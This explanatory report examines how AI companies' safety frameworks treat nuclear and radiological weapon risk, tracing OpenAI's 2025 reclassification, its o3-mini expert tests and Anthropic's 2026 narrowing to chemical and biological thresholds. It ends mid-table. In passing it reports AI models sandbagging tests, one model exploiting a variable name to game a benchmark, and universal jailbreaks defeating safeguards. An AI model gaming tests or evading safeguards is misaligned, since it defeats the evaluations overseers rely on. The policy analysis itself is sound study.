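# Nuclear and radiological risk in frontier AI safety frameworks

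## How do AI safety frameworks sort risks, and what are nuclear and radiological risks?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds the most capable AI models names the severe harms it watches for, describes how it tests its models for the abilities behind those harms, and sets out what it will do if a model has those abilities. These frameworks usually cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Their treatment of nuclear and radiological weapons has varied more. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counted them among its tested risks from December 2023, then moved them to a list of subjects for further study in April 2025. At that time, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, kept them in a joint category with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's current weapon thresholds cover only chemical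 and biological weapons, and OpenAI has since brought back the joint category, at least in name, in a second document written to comply with new laws.

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit that proposed the idea. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California law and European Union rules now call for something similar.

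### From a feared harm to a release decision

Companies word their frameworks quite differently, but the main components are much the same. Cyberattack is the easiest risk to trace through them because a model recently reached the top threshold for it.

The company first decides whether a kind of harm is severe enough to belong in its framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk that OpenAI tests for at each major release must also meet other criteria, including that staff can measure the relevant ability. The company's ordinary rules and moderation cover lesser misuse.

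The next step is a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how. In cybersecurity, for example, few people have the skill to find an unknown flaw in a well-defended system and turn it into a working attack. A model that did both on request would remove that limit.

The company uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines this threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk, High and Critical. A model at High would significantly worsen an existing danger, and a model at Critical would create an unprecedented kind of danger. For cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model with the right tools can find and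 exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human guidance.

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a test of dangerous ability, even though an attacker who got around the refusals could still use that ability. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its strongest settings. It treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of a finished model. OpenAI runs automated tests first. If a score passes a level set beforehand, the company may investigate further, for instance by red-teaming, in which people try to make the system do harm. Google DeepMind adds a margin by setting "alert thresholds" that a model should reach some way before the critical level, because the model may improve between rounds of testing.

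For every kind of weapon, a low score on these tests can help rule out an ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, because the test only stands in for the real task. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document of May 2026, acknowledges this and adds that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule the ability out.

A model over the threshold needs two kinds of safeguards. The first limits what users can get from the model, and includes training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, checking who gets access, and running classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations into benign and concerning ones. The second protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because someone who steals them can remove the refusals and use the model without being monitored.

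At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject. METR found conditions for holding back a release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI has used its process on its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, further tests persuaded the company that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it needed stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that the company was revising its own framework after Astra came near that threshold.

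Frameworks also differ in how firmly their thresholds bind the companies that wrote them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

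### Uplift and its baseline

Most weapon thresholds are based on uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI model compared with what they could do without it. Measured uplift depends heavily on how that baseline is defined.

An uplift figure means almost nothing without a baseline. Suppose a hundred people with no experience each try to mend a washing machine. Ten succeed unaided, fifty succeed with the manual and a search engine, and sixty succeed when they also have a new chatbot. The chatbot and the other aids together add fifty successes compared with working unaided, but the chatbot adds only ten compared with the manual and search engine. If fifty-eight people could already succeed with a rival's older chatbot, the new one adds two.

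The companies use different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) compared models with textbooks and search engines for its lowest risk level. Since 2025, OpenAI has compared them with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon gives as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline is a little more lenient because help that chatbots could already give in 2023 doesn't count as uplift, while OpenAI's current baseline and Google DeepMind's count all of a chatbot's help.

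Each of these current baselines is set in the past because, if a company compared every new model with the best one already on sale, each release would look like a small step even while the total help available to a weapon maker rose steeply. Developers can still consider other available models when deciding whether to release their own. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it judges the remaining risk. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis, and requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve any risk report in which it plays a major part. A model can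 therefore cross a threshold measured against a past baseline and still be released because it adds little risk beyond that of models already available.

Uplift also depends on the person using the model and which step of the job is holding them up. A professional repairer would gain almost nothing from the chatbot, which is why weapon thresholds usually specify a user, such as a novice with basic technical training or an expert team with state funding. Even perfect instructions won't fix a washing machine that needs a part nobody will sell, because a model can supply only knowledge and advice. This limit is one of the main points of dispute about uplift for nuclear weapons.

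### Two weapons with different needs

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction. When a neutron splits the nucleus of a suitable heavy atom, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split causes more than one other on average, the reaction grows, and within a tiny fraction of a second it releases far more energy than any conventional explosive of the same weight. Very few materials can sustain such a reaction, and in practice weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known in arms-control policy as fissile materials. Neither occurs naturally in usable form. Producing them takes large industrial plants, and governments guard existing stocks. Knowledge alone is not enough to produce a chain reaction without one of these materials.

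A radiological weapon does harm by spreading radioactive material or exposing people to it. The best-known example is the "dirty bomb", which scatters the material with ordinary explosives and produces a blast no bigger than those explosives would alone. The radiation comes from radioactive decay, in which unstable atoms emit radiation spontaneously. This requires no chain reaction, so the material need not be fissile. Hospitals and factories use strongly radioactive sources under licence. The harm is mostly contamination and fear, on a much smaller scale than a nuclear explosion.

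Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and a large body of engineering knowledge, much of it secret. The main barrier to a radiological weapon is control over radioactive sources, and secret knowledge matters much less. OpenAI describes the two risks as related but distinct.

### How four weapons came to share an abbreviation

Militaries grouped these weapons together long before AI policy existed. Cold War armies trained for "ABC" (atomic, biological and chemical) warfare, and later for "NBC", with "nuclear" in place of "atomic". The grouping made sense for soldiers, who used much the same masks, suits, detectors and decontamination procedures against all three. Around the turn of the century, planners added radiological weapons as they began to worry about terrorists and industrial accidents as well as enemy armies. After the attacks of September 2001, CBRN (chemical, biological,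 radiological and nuclear) also became a standard term for fire services, hospitals and civil-defence agencies.

The four types of weapon require similar responses, but the ways people make them have much less in common. Those differences matter when an AI company asks whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

CBRN entered AI policy in 2023 through the US government. In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test their systems for biological, chemical and radiological risks, among others. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that used the full term CBRN. It defined a class of powerful models partly by whether they could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) In December OpenAI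 made CBRN one of the four risk categories in its first framework. OpenAI said it grouped risks for efficiency and to keep the list short. But it already distinguished between the risks within CBRN, noting that chemical and biological weapons called for especially drastic action because their material requirements are lighter.

### Three ways to treat the risk

If a company gives nuclear and radiological risk its own category, it needs a separate threat model, threshold and set of tests for that category, and cannot use a model's biology results instead. None of the twelve policies in METR's survey has a separate category for nuclear weapons, although the Emirati company G42 has one for biological weapons.

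A merged CBRN category, in which one threshold formally covers all four kinds of weapon, is more common and appears in six of the twelve policies. However, the single rating can rest on tests of whichever weapon is easiest to test for, and readers may not be able to tell. OpenAI does this openly on a smaller scale, using biological tests as the indicator for both biological and chemical weapons in its current combined category.

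In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk from a Tracked Category to a Research Category. OpenAI tests for Tracked Category risks at each covered release, and these risks can hold a release back. Research Categories have no thresholds and no required tests before release. OpenAI still develops threat models and ways to measure models' nuclear and radiological abilities. It may also still train models to refuse questions about building nuclear or radiological weapons, and check that they do.

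Anthropic's latest thresholds fit none of these descriptions because they do not name nuclear or radiological weapons. Google DeepMind has no entry for 2023 because it published its first framework in May 2024, according to the version dates in *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Merged CBRN category (December) | Area of study (April) | Area of study in the Preparedness Framework, under revision as of August; merged CBRN category, in name, in the compliance document of May |
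| Anthropic | One general threshold for catastrophic misuse (September) | Merged CBRN category (March and May versions) | None of the three: weapon thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons (since February; latest version July) |
| Google DeepMind | No framework yet | Merged CBRN category (September version) | Merged CBRN category (April version) |

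## Why did OpenAI move nuclear and radiological risk to a research category?

OpenAI explained the move in one paragraph of its April 2025 framework. It said that the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that the materials and equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can study the risk fully without access to classified information. This explanation is easier to judge alongside the promises OpenAI made in 2023 and the nuclear-risk tests it ran on its models in between.

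### One scale for four kinds of weapon

In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each tracked risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and gave chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats a single rating. A Low model was about as useful to a weapon maker as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gave real help to experts trying to make a known weapon. A High model gave that help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or let an expert develop a new kind of threat. A Critical model would let anyone make a known weapon, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process itself through connected tools.

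OpenAI gave each model two ratings per category, one before safeguards and one after. It promised to release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place, and to continue developing it only if it scored High or below. Exceeding a limit in one category was enough to block release or further development. In principle, OpenAI could therefore have had to hold back a model that helped a beginner make a radiological weapon, even if the model provided no useful information about biology.

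The category's details were mostly biological, though. OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course, and its example of a highly dangerous new threat was a disease agent as bad as those in the top class of the US government's ranking. To illustrate the evidence for a Low rating, it described a hypothetical trial in which biologists wrote instructions for producing a dangerous agent, and those with a search engine and a GPT model did equally well as those with only a search engine. OpenAI then added one sentence saying that the same held for specialists in chemistry, nuclear and radiological subjects. It described no nuclear trial, and asking nuclear physicists to write biological instructions would probably reveal little about nuclear risk.

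### The nuclear tests of early 2025

OpenAI later built tests for nuclear and radiological risk and published the results in system cards, the reports a company releases on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The most direct test is described in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* of January 2025. The contractor Scale recruited ten experts in radiological and nuclear subjects, who learned a four-step rating scale and took a 20-question quiz on it. They then talked to a version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The experts looked for ways the model could help someone make a weapon and rated each conversation.

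They held 123 conversations and rated 61 Low, 54 Medium and eight High. Several further expert reviews lowered all eight High ratings to Medium or Low. OpenAI did not explain what the reviewers had disagreed about. When it gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the version of the model meant for release, all the answers were rated Low, and most were refusals.

OpenAI concluded that o3-mini could not meaningfully help develop radiological or nuclear weapons. This conclusion covers only the release version, which had learned to refuse, so it does not contradict the 54 Medium ratings, even though Medium was defined as meaningfully better assistance. Specialists thought that, without the refusals, at least 44% of the conversations reached Medium, the level at which a model helps people who are already experts. This is weaker than help for beginners, but experts are the people most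 likely to make progress on a nuclear weapon.

The other two tests were sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert knowledge, calculation and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn on the job and rarely write down. The questions were not online, so a model with web access could not look up the answers.

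Deep research, an OpenAI system that browses the web and writes long reports, did best on both. It scored 77% on the 222 questions (OpenAI, *GPT-4.5 System Card*) and 74% on the 87 harder ones (OpenAI, *Deep Research System Card*, 2025). On the larger set it was only slightly ahead of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which all scored about the same. Scores varied more on the harder set, where, for example, o3-mini did about 10% worse than its larger predecessor, o1.

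The score of 74% is hard to interpret because OpenAI's discussion of the two nuclear sets includes no human score. Readers cannot tell whether 74% is what a good student would get or better than most professionals. In the same card, OpenAI did compare deep research with human specialists on several biology tests. On one set of questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, the model scored up to 72%, while the consensus answers of a group of experts scored 80%. The 74% also mostly reflects knowledge relevant to radiological weapons and sabotage, since most of the harder nuclear set concerned radioactive material, attacks on nuclear facilities and the evasion of detectors. Only two of the listed topics, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, bear directly on a nuclear explosive.

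OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had used no classified information, which limited their ability to assess some steps in making a weapon. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. It also pointed to the physical barriers, above all the need for fissile material. From the unclassified evidence, it judged that neither deep research nor GPT-4.5 could meaningfully assist with nuclear or radiological weapons, but added that "this assessment is limited by what we can test".

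None of this affected the rating. The Safety Advisory Group rated deep research Medium for CBRN because, OpenAI said, the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The chapter on chemical and biological threats opened with that score, while the chapter on radiological and nuclear threats had none. OpenAI said it concentrated its CBRN work on chemical and biological weapons because they have the lowest barriers to entry. So nuclear risk had lost most of its influence on OpenAI's decisions before the company changed the framework. It remained in the category's name, and staff ran tests for it, but no nuclear result led to a separate rating.

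### Five criteria and one paragraph of reasons

Seven weeks after the deep research card, on 15 April 2025, OpenAI published Version 2 of the framework. It now tracks a risk only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework by Meta:

1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
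3. Severe: there is a believable way for the harm to reach the framework's bar for severe harm.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, and with tools like those available in 2021, the harm could not happen at that scale, at that cost or at the hands of that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

A risk that could contribute to severe harm but does not meet all five criteria can become a Research Category. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risk one of these, along with four kinds of model behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on tests.

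OpenAI grants that basic information about weapon design is public but argues that this is not enough to make a working weapon. It also argues that the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment rule out a full study outside a classified setting. It promised to work with US national security officials on how best to assess the risk.

Low severity was not the reason for the move. OpenAI judged nuclear risk to be substantially more severe than radiological risk and said it would therefore put nuclear research first.

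The paragraph does not name the criterion that nuclear risk failed, but the rest of the document makes it fairly clear. OpenAI gives two reasons why an ability might be in a Research Category. It may need more study before anyone can measure it rigorously, or it may cause no direct harm but weaken the safeguards against other risks. A nuclear weapon causes direct harm, so nuclear risk must be there because it is hard to measure. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), supports this reading by describing Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

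### The criteria applied to a nuclear threat

OpenAI published no verdict for each criterion. The assessment that follows is independent analysis, and OpenAI has not endorsed it.

A nuclear weapon easily meets two of the criteria. One explosion in a city could kill many more people than the severity threshold requires, and the deaths would begin immediately. Building a weapon takes years, and inspectors or intelligence agencies may notice in time, but the weapon still meets the fifth criterion, which concerns what happens after the harm occurs.

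Plausibility and novelty are harder to judge because both depend on who is building the weapon, and a scenario that meets one criterion tends to fall short on the other. A government with a nuclear industry could plausibly use a strong model to save its engineers time, but governments have been building nuclear weapons without AI since the 1940s, so the outcome would not be new. A small group with no fissile material would be doing something new if it succeeded, since no such group has ever built a nuclear weapon. But its success is much less plausible, because no chatbot can supply the material.

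The fourth criterion allows for a case between these two, since a familiar harm counts as new if AI brings it within reach of a different attacker or makes it much cheaper. A government with a small nuclear industry and few specialists might finish a secret programme only because a model did some of the specialists' work. That threat would be both plausible and new. OpenAI seems to have had something like it in mind, because its description of the Research Category covers a model that helps someone develop or obtain a nuclear threat much faster and without detection. Nuclear risk therefore arguably meets both criteria, but only for a narrow group of attackers and only if the model helps a lot. How much it could help is disputed.

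Nuclear risk does not meet the measurability criterion, which requires tests that closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI had tests, but they left out the classified steps, which it could not see. Staff without access to those steps also have no reliable way to grade a model's answers about them.

Little of the knowledge needed for radiological weapons is secret, so questions like Hecla's come much closer to measuring the relevant capability than they do for nuclear weapons. The severity criterion is harder to meet, because a dirty bomb would probably kill few people and could reach OpenAI's threshold only through the economic cost of contamination. The fifth criterion is also doubtful, because people can leave a contaminated area and at least partly clean it up.

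The combined category joins nuclear risk, which is severe and hard to measure, with radiological risk, which is less severe and easier to measure. OpenAI gave one explanation for moving both, and nearly all of it concerns nuclear weapons. OpenAI didn't explain why it could not have kept the tests for radiological risk alone.

### Is difficulty of measurement a reason to track a risk less?

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's choice, because a capability threshold is useful only if some result could show that a model has crossed it. Without meaningful scores, the threshold either never takes effect or takes effect on a guess. An unreliable rating can also mislead people, as the Medium rating for CBRN in February 2025 may have done. Taking nuclear risk out of the category made the lack of reliable tests visible.

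The objection is that a risk does not become smaller because a company can't measure it. OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five criteria, so a very severe risk with no good test ranks below a less severe one with a good test. Also, a risk counts as measurable if OpenAI can construct or adopt a test, so a developer that invested less in testing would have fewer obligations. OpenAI partly answers this by promising to invest in better nuclear tests, but it set no deadline.

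OpenAI's position is harder to defend because it still tracks chemical risk, even though biological tests stand in for chemical ones. OpenAI puts the biological tests first because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. This indirect measure is defensible, since biology and chemistry share some laboratory skills, whereas a biology test reveals almost nothing about nuclear engineering. But the arrangement is also useful because when a model reaches High on biological tests, the stronger safeguards apply to chemical weapons too, whatever the model knows about chemistry. Nuclear risk would presumably have received the same protection if it had stayed in the group, although its rating would have been no better informed.

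OpenAI has also kept tracking other risks when its tests for them turned out to be poor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives several examples from biology, where the company has been looking for tests of its Critical threshold. OpenAI retired a test on predicting how proteins bind, partly because some versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name that each question had a single right answer. It retired another because the marking relied on a computer model's predictions instead of laboratory results. For a new test, on predicting how viruses that infect bacteria evolve, OpenAI wrote that it was difficult to set a pass mark, and it chose a preliminary one after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It had also replaced some tests of AI self-improvement, because models had nearly reached the maximum score or because some of the problems were impossible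 to solve under test conditions.

In these cases OpenAI responded to a bad test by writing a better one, and the category stayed where it was. OpenAI's staff and contractors could write the new biological tests themselves, whereas a good nuclear test depends on the government, which may not cooperate and controls what the company may publish afterwards. This explains why OpenAI could not develop a good nuclear test alone, but it is a weaker reason to stop requiring the unclassified tests, which already existed and were cheap to run again.

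Version 2 also contains another way to handle a risk that is hard to measure. If a model might be deliberately underperforming on tests, one response OpenAI lists is to assume a conservative upper bound on its ability. For nuclear risk, this would mean treating a strong model as over the threshold until someone with the right access showed that it was not. Nuclear engineers, students and arms-control researchers would then run into more refusals. The extra expense of securing the model would probably be small now, since OpenAI already has to meet its High security standard for models that reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

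The physical barriers make a nuclear attack less likely, which bears on plausibility, but they do not make it harder to test what a model knows. OpenAI had already acknowledged the difference in material requirements in 2023, and it still tracked all four kinds of weapon. The new elements in 2025 were the measurability criterion and a year's experience of trying to build the tests.

### What a Research Category requires

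For each Research Category, OpenAI has committed to developing threat models, working on better ways to measure the relevant capability, publishing summaries of its findings where feasible, and periodically reviewing the latest research. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results of these reviews and considers whether to recommend changing the framework.

| | Tracked Category | Nuclear and radiological risk as a Research Category |
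|---|---|---|
| Tests of ability | Automated tests before each covered release, and deeper study if the results call for it | Work on developing tests, with no deadline and no link to a release |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | None |
| Effect on a model | Adequate safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A "potential response": stronger safeguards, and perhaps further action, in consultation with the US government |
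| Publication | Test results for each category with major releases | Summaries of findings where feasible |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluation of a model's abilities if a release warrants it and testers are available | Collaboration with outside experts on the research |

The entry for nuclear and radiological risk describes a level of capability that would worry OpenAI, which a model would reach if it could make a real difference to someone's ability to create a radiological threat, or greatly speed up a nuclear one unnoticed. This reads much like a threshold, but OpenAI has not promised to check whether a model has reached it, and the entry lists a response only as a possibility. For a model that can survive and copy itself without human help, the listed response is to make that risk a Tracked Category. The nuclear entry doesn't mention this step, although OpenAI says in general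 that a Research Category may mature into a tracked one.

OpenAI still checks how well its models refuse requests for help with building weapons, but the o3-mini conversations show why these checks can't replace testing the unrestricted model. Refusal checks alone would have shown that the release version refused most of the worst prompts, but not how much the model would have helped without those refusals.

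### Reactions to the change

The nuclear decision attracted little criticism. Journalists and commentators were more interested in persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework altogether on the same day. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a *Fortune* report published the next day, had the removal of manipulation and disinformation in its headline.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI policy closely, disliked much of the new framework but accepted this change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he wrote that he was fine with narrowing CBRN to biological and chemical risk, and said of the nuclear demotion, "I can live with that". He considers biological weapons by far the biggest threat of the four and thinks a company has to set priorities. AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors the safety practices of AI companies, lists the new Research Categories,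 including nuclear and radiological risk, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and comments that this "seems good".

Mowshowitz accepted the move for a different reason than OpenAI gave. He said nuclear risk matters less than biological risk, while OpenAI said it could not test for nuclear risk properly. If he is right, the decision stands even if OpenAI finds a way to test. But OpenAI should return nuclear risk to the tracked group once it has a good classified test if its stated reason is the real one and the risk also meets the other criteria.

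AI Lab Watch also concluded that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. That criticism was about the rules for Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required reports. The promises for Research Categories, which include nuclear and radiological risk, are even looser, so outsiders would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken one.

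### Since April 2025

OpenAI's later system cards show how much an outside reader can learn about a tracked risk. In February 2025, deep research became the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for cybersecurity, and in biology the company thought its models were "on the cusp" of helping beginners create known threats. By mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, it treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. In September 2026, Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity. Although OpenAI dropped the two lower levels of its scale during this period, the assessed risk clearly rose, and OpenAI published test results at each step.

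There is no comparable series for nuclear risk. The ratings that open the GPT-5.6 card cover the three Tracked Categories, including AI self-improvement, where none of the models reached High. With Astra, OpenAI reported tests of dangerous ability in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also tested the model's biological abilities, and the security company Irregular tested its cyber abilities. None of the seven points OpenAI listed as the most important to know about the launch's safety concerns nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI's fixed set of tests for attempts to get around the model's refusals used prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Some of the violent prompts may have involved other kinds of weapons, but OpenAI did not report a separate nuclear result for this set.

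These omissions are consistent with the framework, which does not require nuclear tests or ratings. They also don't prove that OpenAI has stopped working on the subject, since some findings may be classified or too sensitive to publish, and OpenAI promised public summaries only where feasible. But they limit what outsiders can conclude. The question-set scores and expert ratings of early 2025, and the judgement that the models could not meaningfully assist a weapon maker, apply to o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. OpenAI's models have improved greatly since then.

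Despite the rise in ability, OpenAI seems to have still been using Version 2 of its framework, at least for cybersecurity, when Astra passed the Critical level in that category. Astra's system card defines that level in almost the same words OpenAI used in April 2025. OpenAI had written in Version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, and Constantin reported in August 2026, shortly before Astra passed that level, that a revision was under way.

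The document OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements did not replace the Preparedness Framework either. When announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

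## Did Anthropic keep nuclear risk inside its thresholds?

The wording of Anthropic's thresholds covered nuclear risk until February 2026, when the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and narrowed its weapon thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. When OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to a Research Category in April 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the second added two weeks earlier. By the time of the rewrite, Anthropic's published tests and strongest safeguards had concentrated on biological weapons for most of a year, so the rewrite changed less in practice than in wording.

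### The CBRN thresholds of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic introduced a CBRN threshold in Version 2.0 of the policy, released in October 2024. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI rules, lists CBRN weapon development and autonomous research as the abilities that required stronger safeguards in that version. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline that every model had to meet and ASL-3 as the next level up.

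By Version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had two CBRN thresholds, which differed mainly in who would receive the help:

- **CBRN-3:** the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.
- **CBRN-4:** the model could substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme with its own experts. Examples were designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work and sharply lowering technical barriers.

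Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for both deployment and security once a model reached CBRN-3. The deployment safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and the security safeguards had to stop most thieves other than states from stealing its weights. Anthropic required this because such a model could let many more people cause this sort of damage, with no clear prospect of defences improving to match. It added CBRN-4 in Version 2.1, in March 2025. It expected to require ASL-4 at that threshold but had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve.

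CBRN-4 suited nuclear weapons much better than CBRN-3 did, because a state may be able to produce its own fissile material. Anthropic's threat model for CBRN-3 also fits nuclear weapons poorly. In Version 2.2, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to hold against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the CBRN-3 danger involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a single trick that defeats the safeguards on many questions) than from theft. Large numbers of amateurs could plausibly give rise to chemical or biological attacks, but are very unlikely to give rise to nuclear ones.

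Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Read literally, this rule made the lack of a good nuclear test a reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 criteria had almost the opposite effect, because OpenAI removed its nuclear threshold for lack of a good test.

Anthropic also had a version of a Research Category, a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but that it did not yet understand well enough to give a threshold. In May 2025 its only entry was cyber operations. Nuclear risk was not on the list because it had a threshold.

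### What the safeguards of May 2025 covered

Anthropic switched on ASL-3 for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In a later post about biological risk, Anthropic described this as a precaution. The model had done well enough on tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons. The new deployment measures were aimed at "certain tasks" related to such weapons, and biological weapons were a major initial focus of both the tests and the measures.

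The test results explain why Anthropic called it a precaution. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a controlled trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the control group's 25%. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the sign that a model needed ASL-3. Opus 4 fell short of that, but the margin of error was 13 percentage points, wide enough to include 2.8. Every participant also made critical mistakes.

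The other tests in the February report were conversations with biosecurity experts, long virology tasks, a set of virology questions with images, and laboratory biology exercises. None of them tests chemistry, but Anthropic presents them all as evidence about "chemical and biological" weapons, using biology to stand in for chemistry as OpenAI does.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that it ran no nuclear or radiological tests itself. The NNSA tested the models and gave the company only high-level results and guidance, which Anthropic did not publish. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes this risk hard for a private firm to evaluate alone. In 2025, outsiders could therefore see OpenAI's test scores but not the NNSA's findings on Anthropic's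 models. However, OpenAI's tests left out the classified steps, which the NNSA's testers presumably knew.

This matters especially for CBRN-4. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic had to confirm that a model under ASL-3 did not need ASL-4. By releasing Opus 4, Anthropic therefore implied that the model would not substantially help a state's nuclear programme. That judgement may well have been correct, and NNSA may have supported it, but Anthropic published no nuclear evidence for it.

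The blocking classifiers were also narrower than the thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans on its policy updates page (Anthropic 2026) for four layers of protection against severe misuse, "particularly" of CBRN technologies: access controls, classifiers that check conversations as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, and a quick response to new jailbreaks. The classifiers it deployed in May 2025 were meant to stop a model helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

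Some of the protection also covered nuclear risk. Securing a model's weights protects all of its capabilities, so a thief seeking nuclear help faces the same obstacles as one seeking biological help. Anthropic's usage policy also prohibits work on all four kinds of weapon. But these protections don't depend on a nuclear threshold. The blocking classifiers were the part of ASL-3 that Anthropic had to build for a particular danger, and it built them for biology. When Anthropic (2026) announced Version 3.0 the following February, it described the ASL-3 deployment standard as "primarily about" chemical and biological weapons, although CBRN-3 had triggered that standard for all four.

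### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The words "nuclear" and "radiological" do not appear in it, and "CBRN" appears only in the log of earlier versions.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons still concerned a person with a basic technical background, as CBRN-3 had, but it covered only chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" instead of all CBRN weapons. The threshold for new weapons changed more. CBRN-4 had been about state programmes. Its successor gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the user, and required potential damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A government's nuclear programme therefore fell outside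 the new threshold both because its weapons were not chemical or biological and because the threshold no longer mentioned states. Even if the threshold had included nuclear weapons, one nuclear explosion in a city would probably not have caused enough damage to meet it.

| Version | In force from | Weapon thresholds |
|---|---|---|
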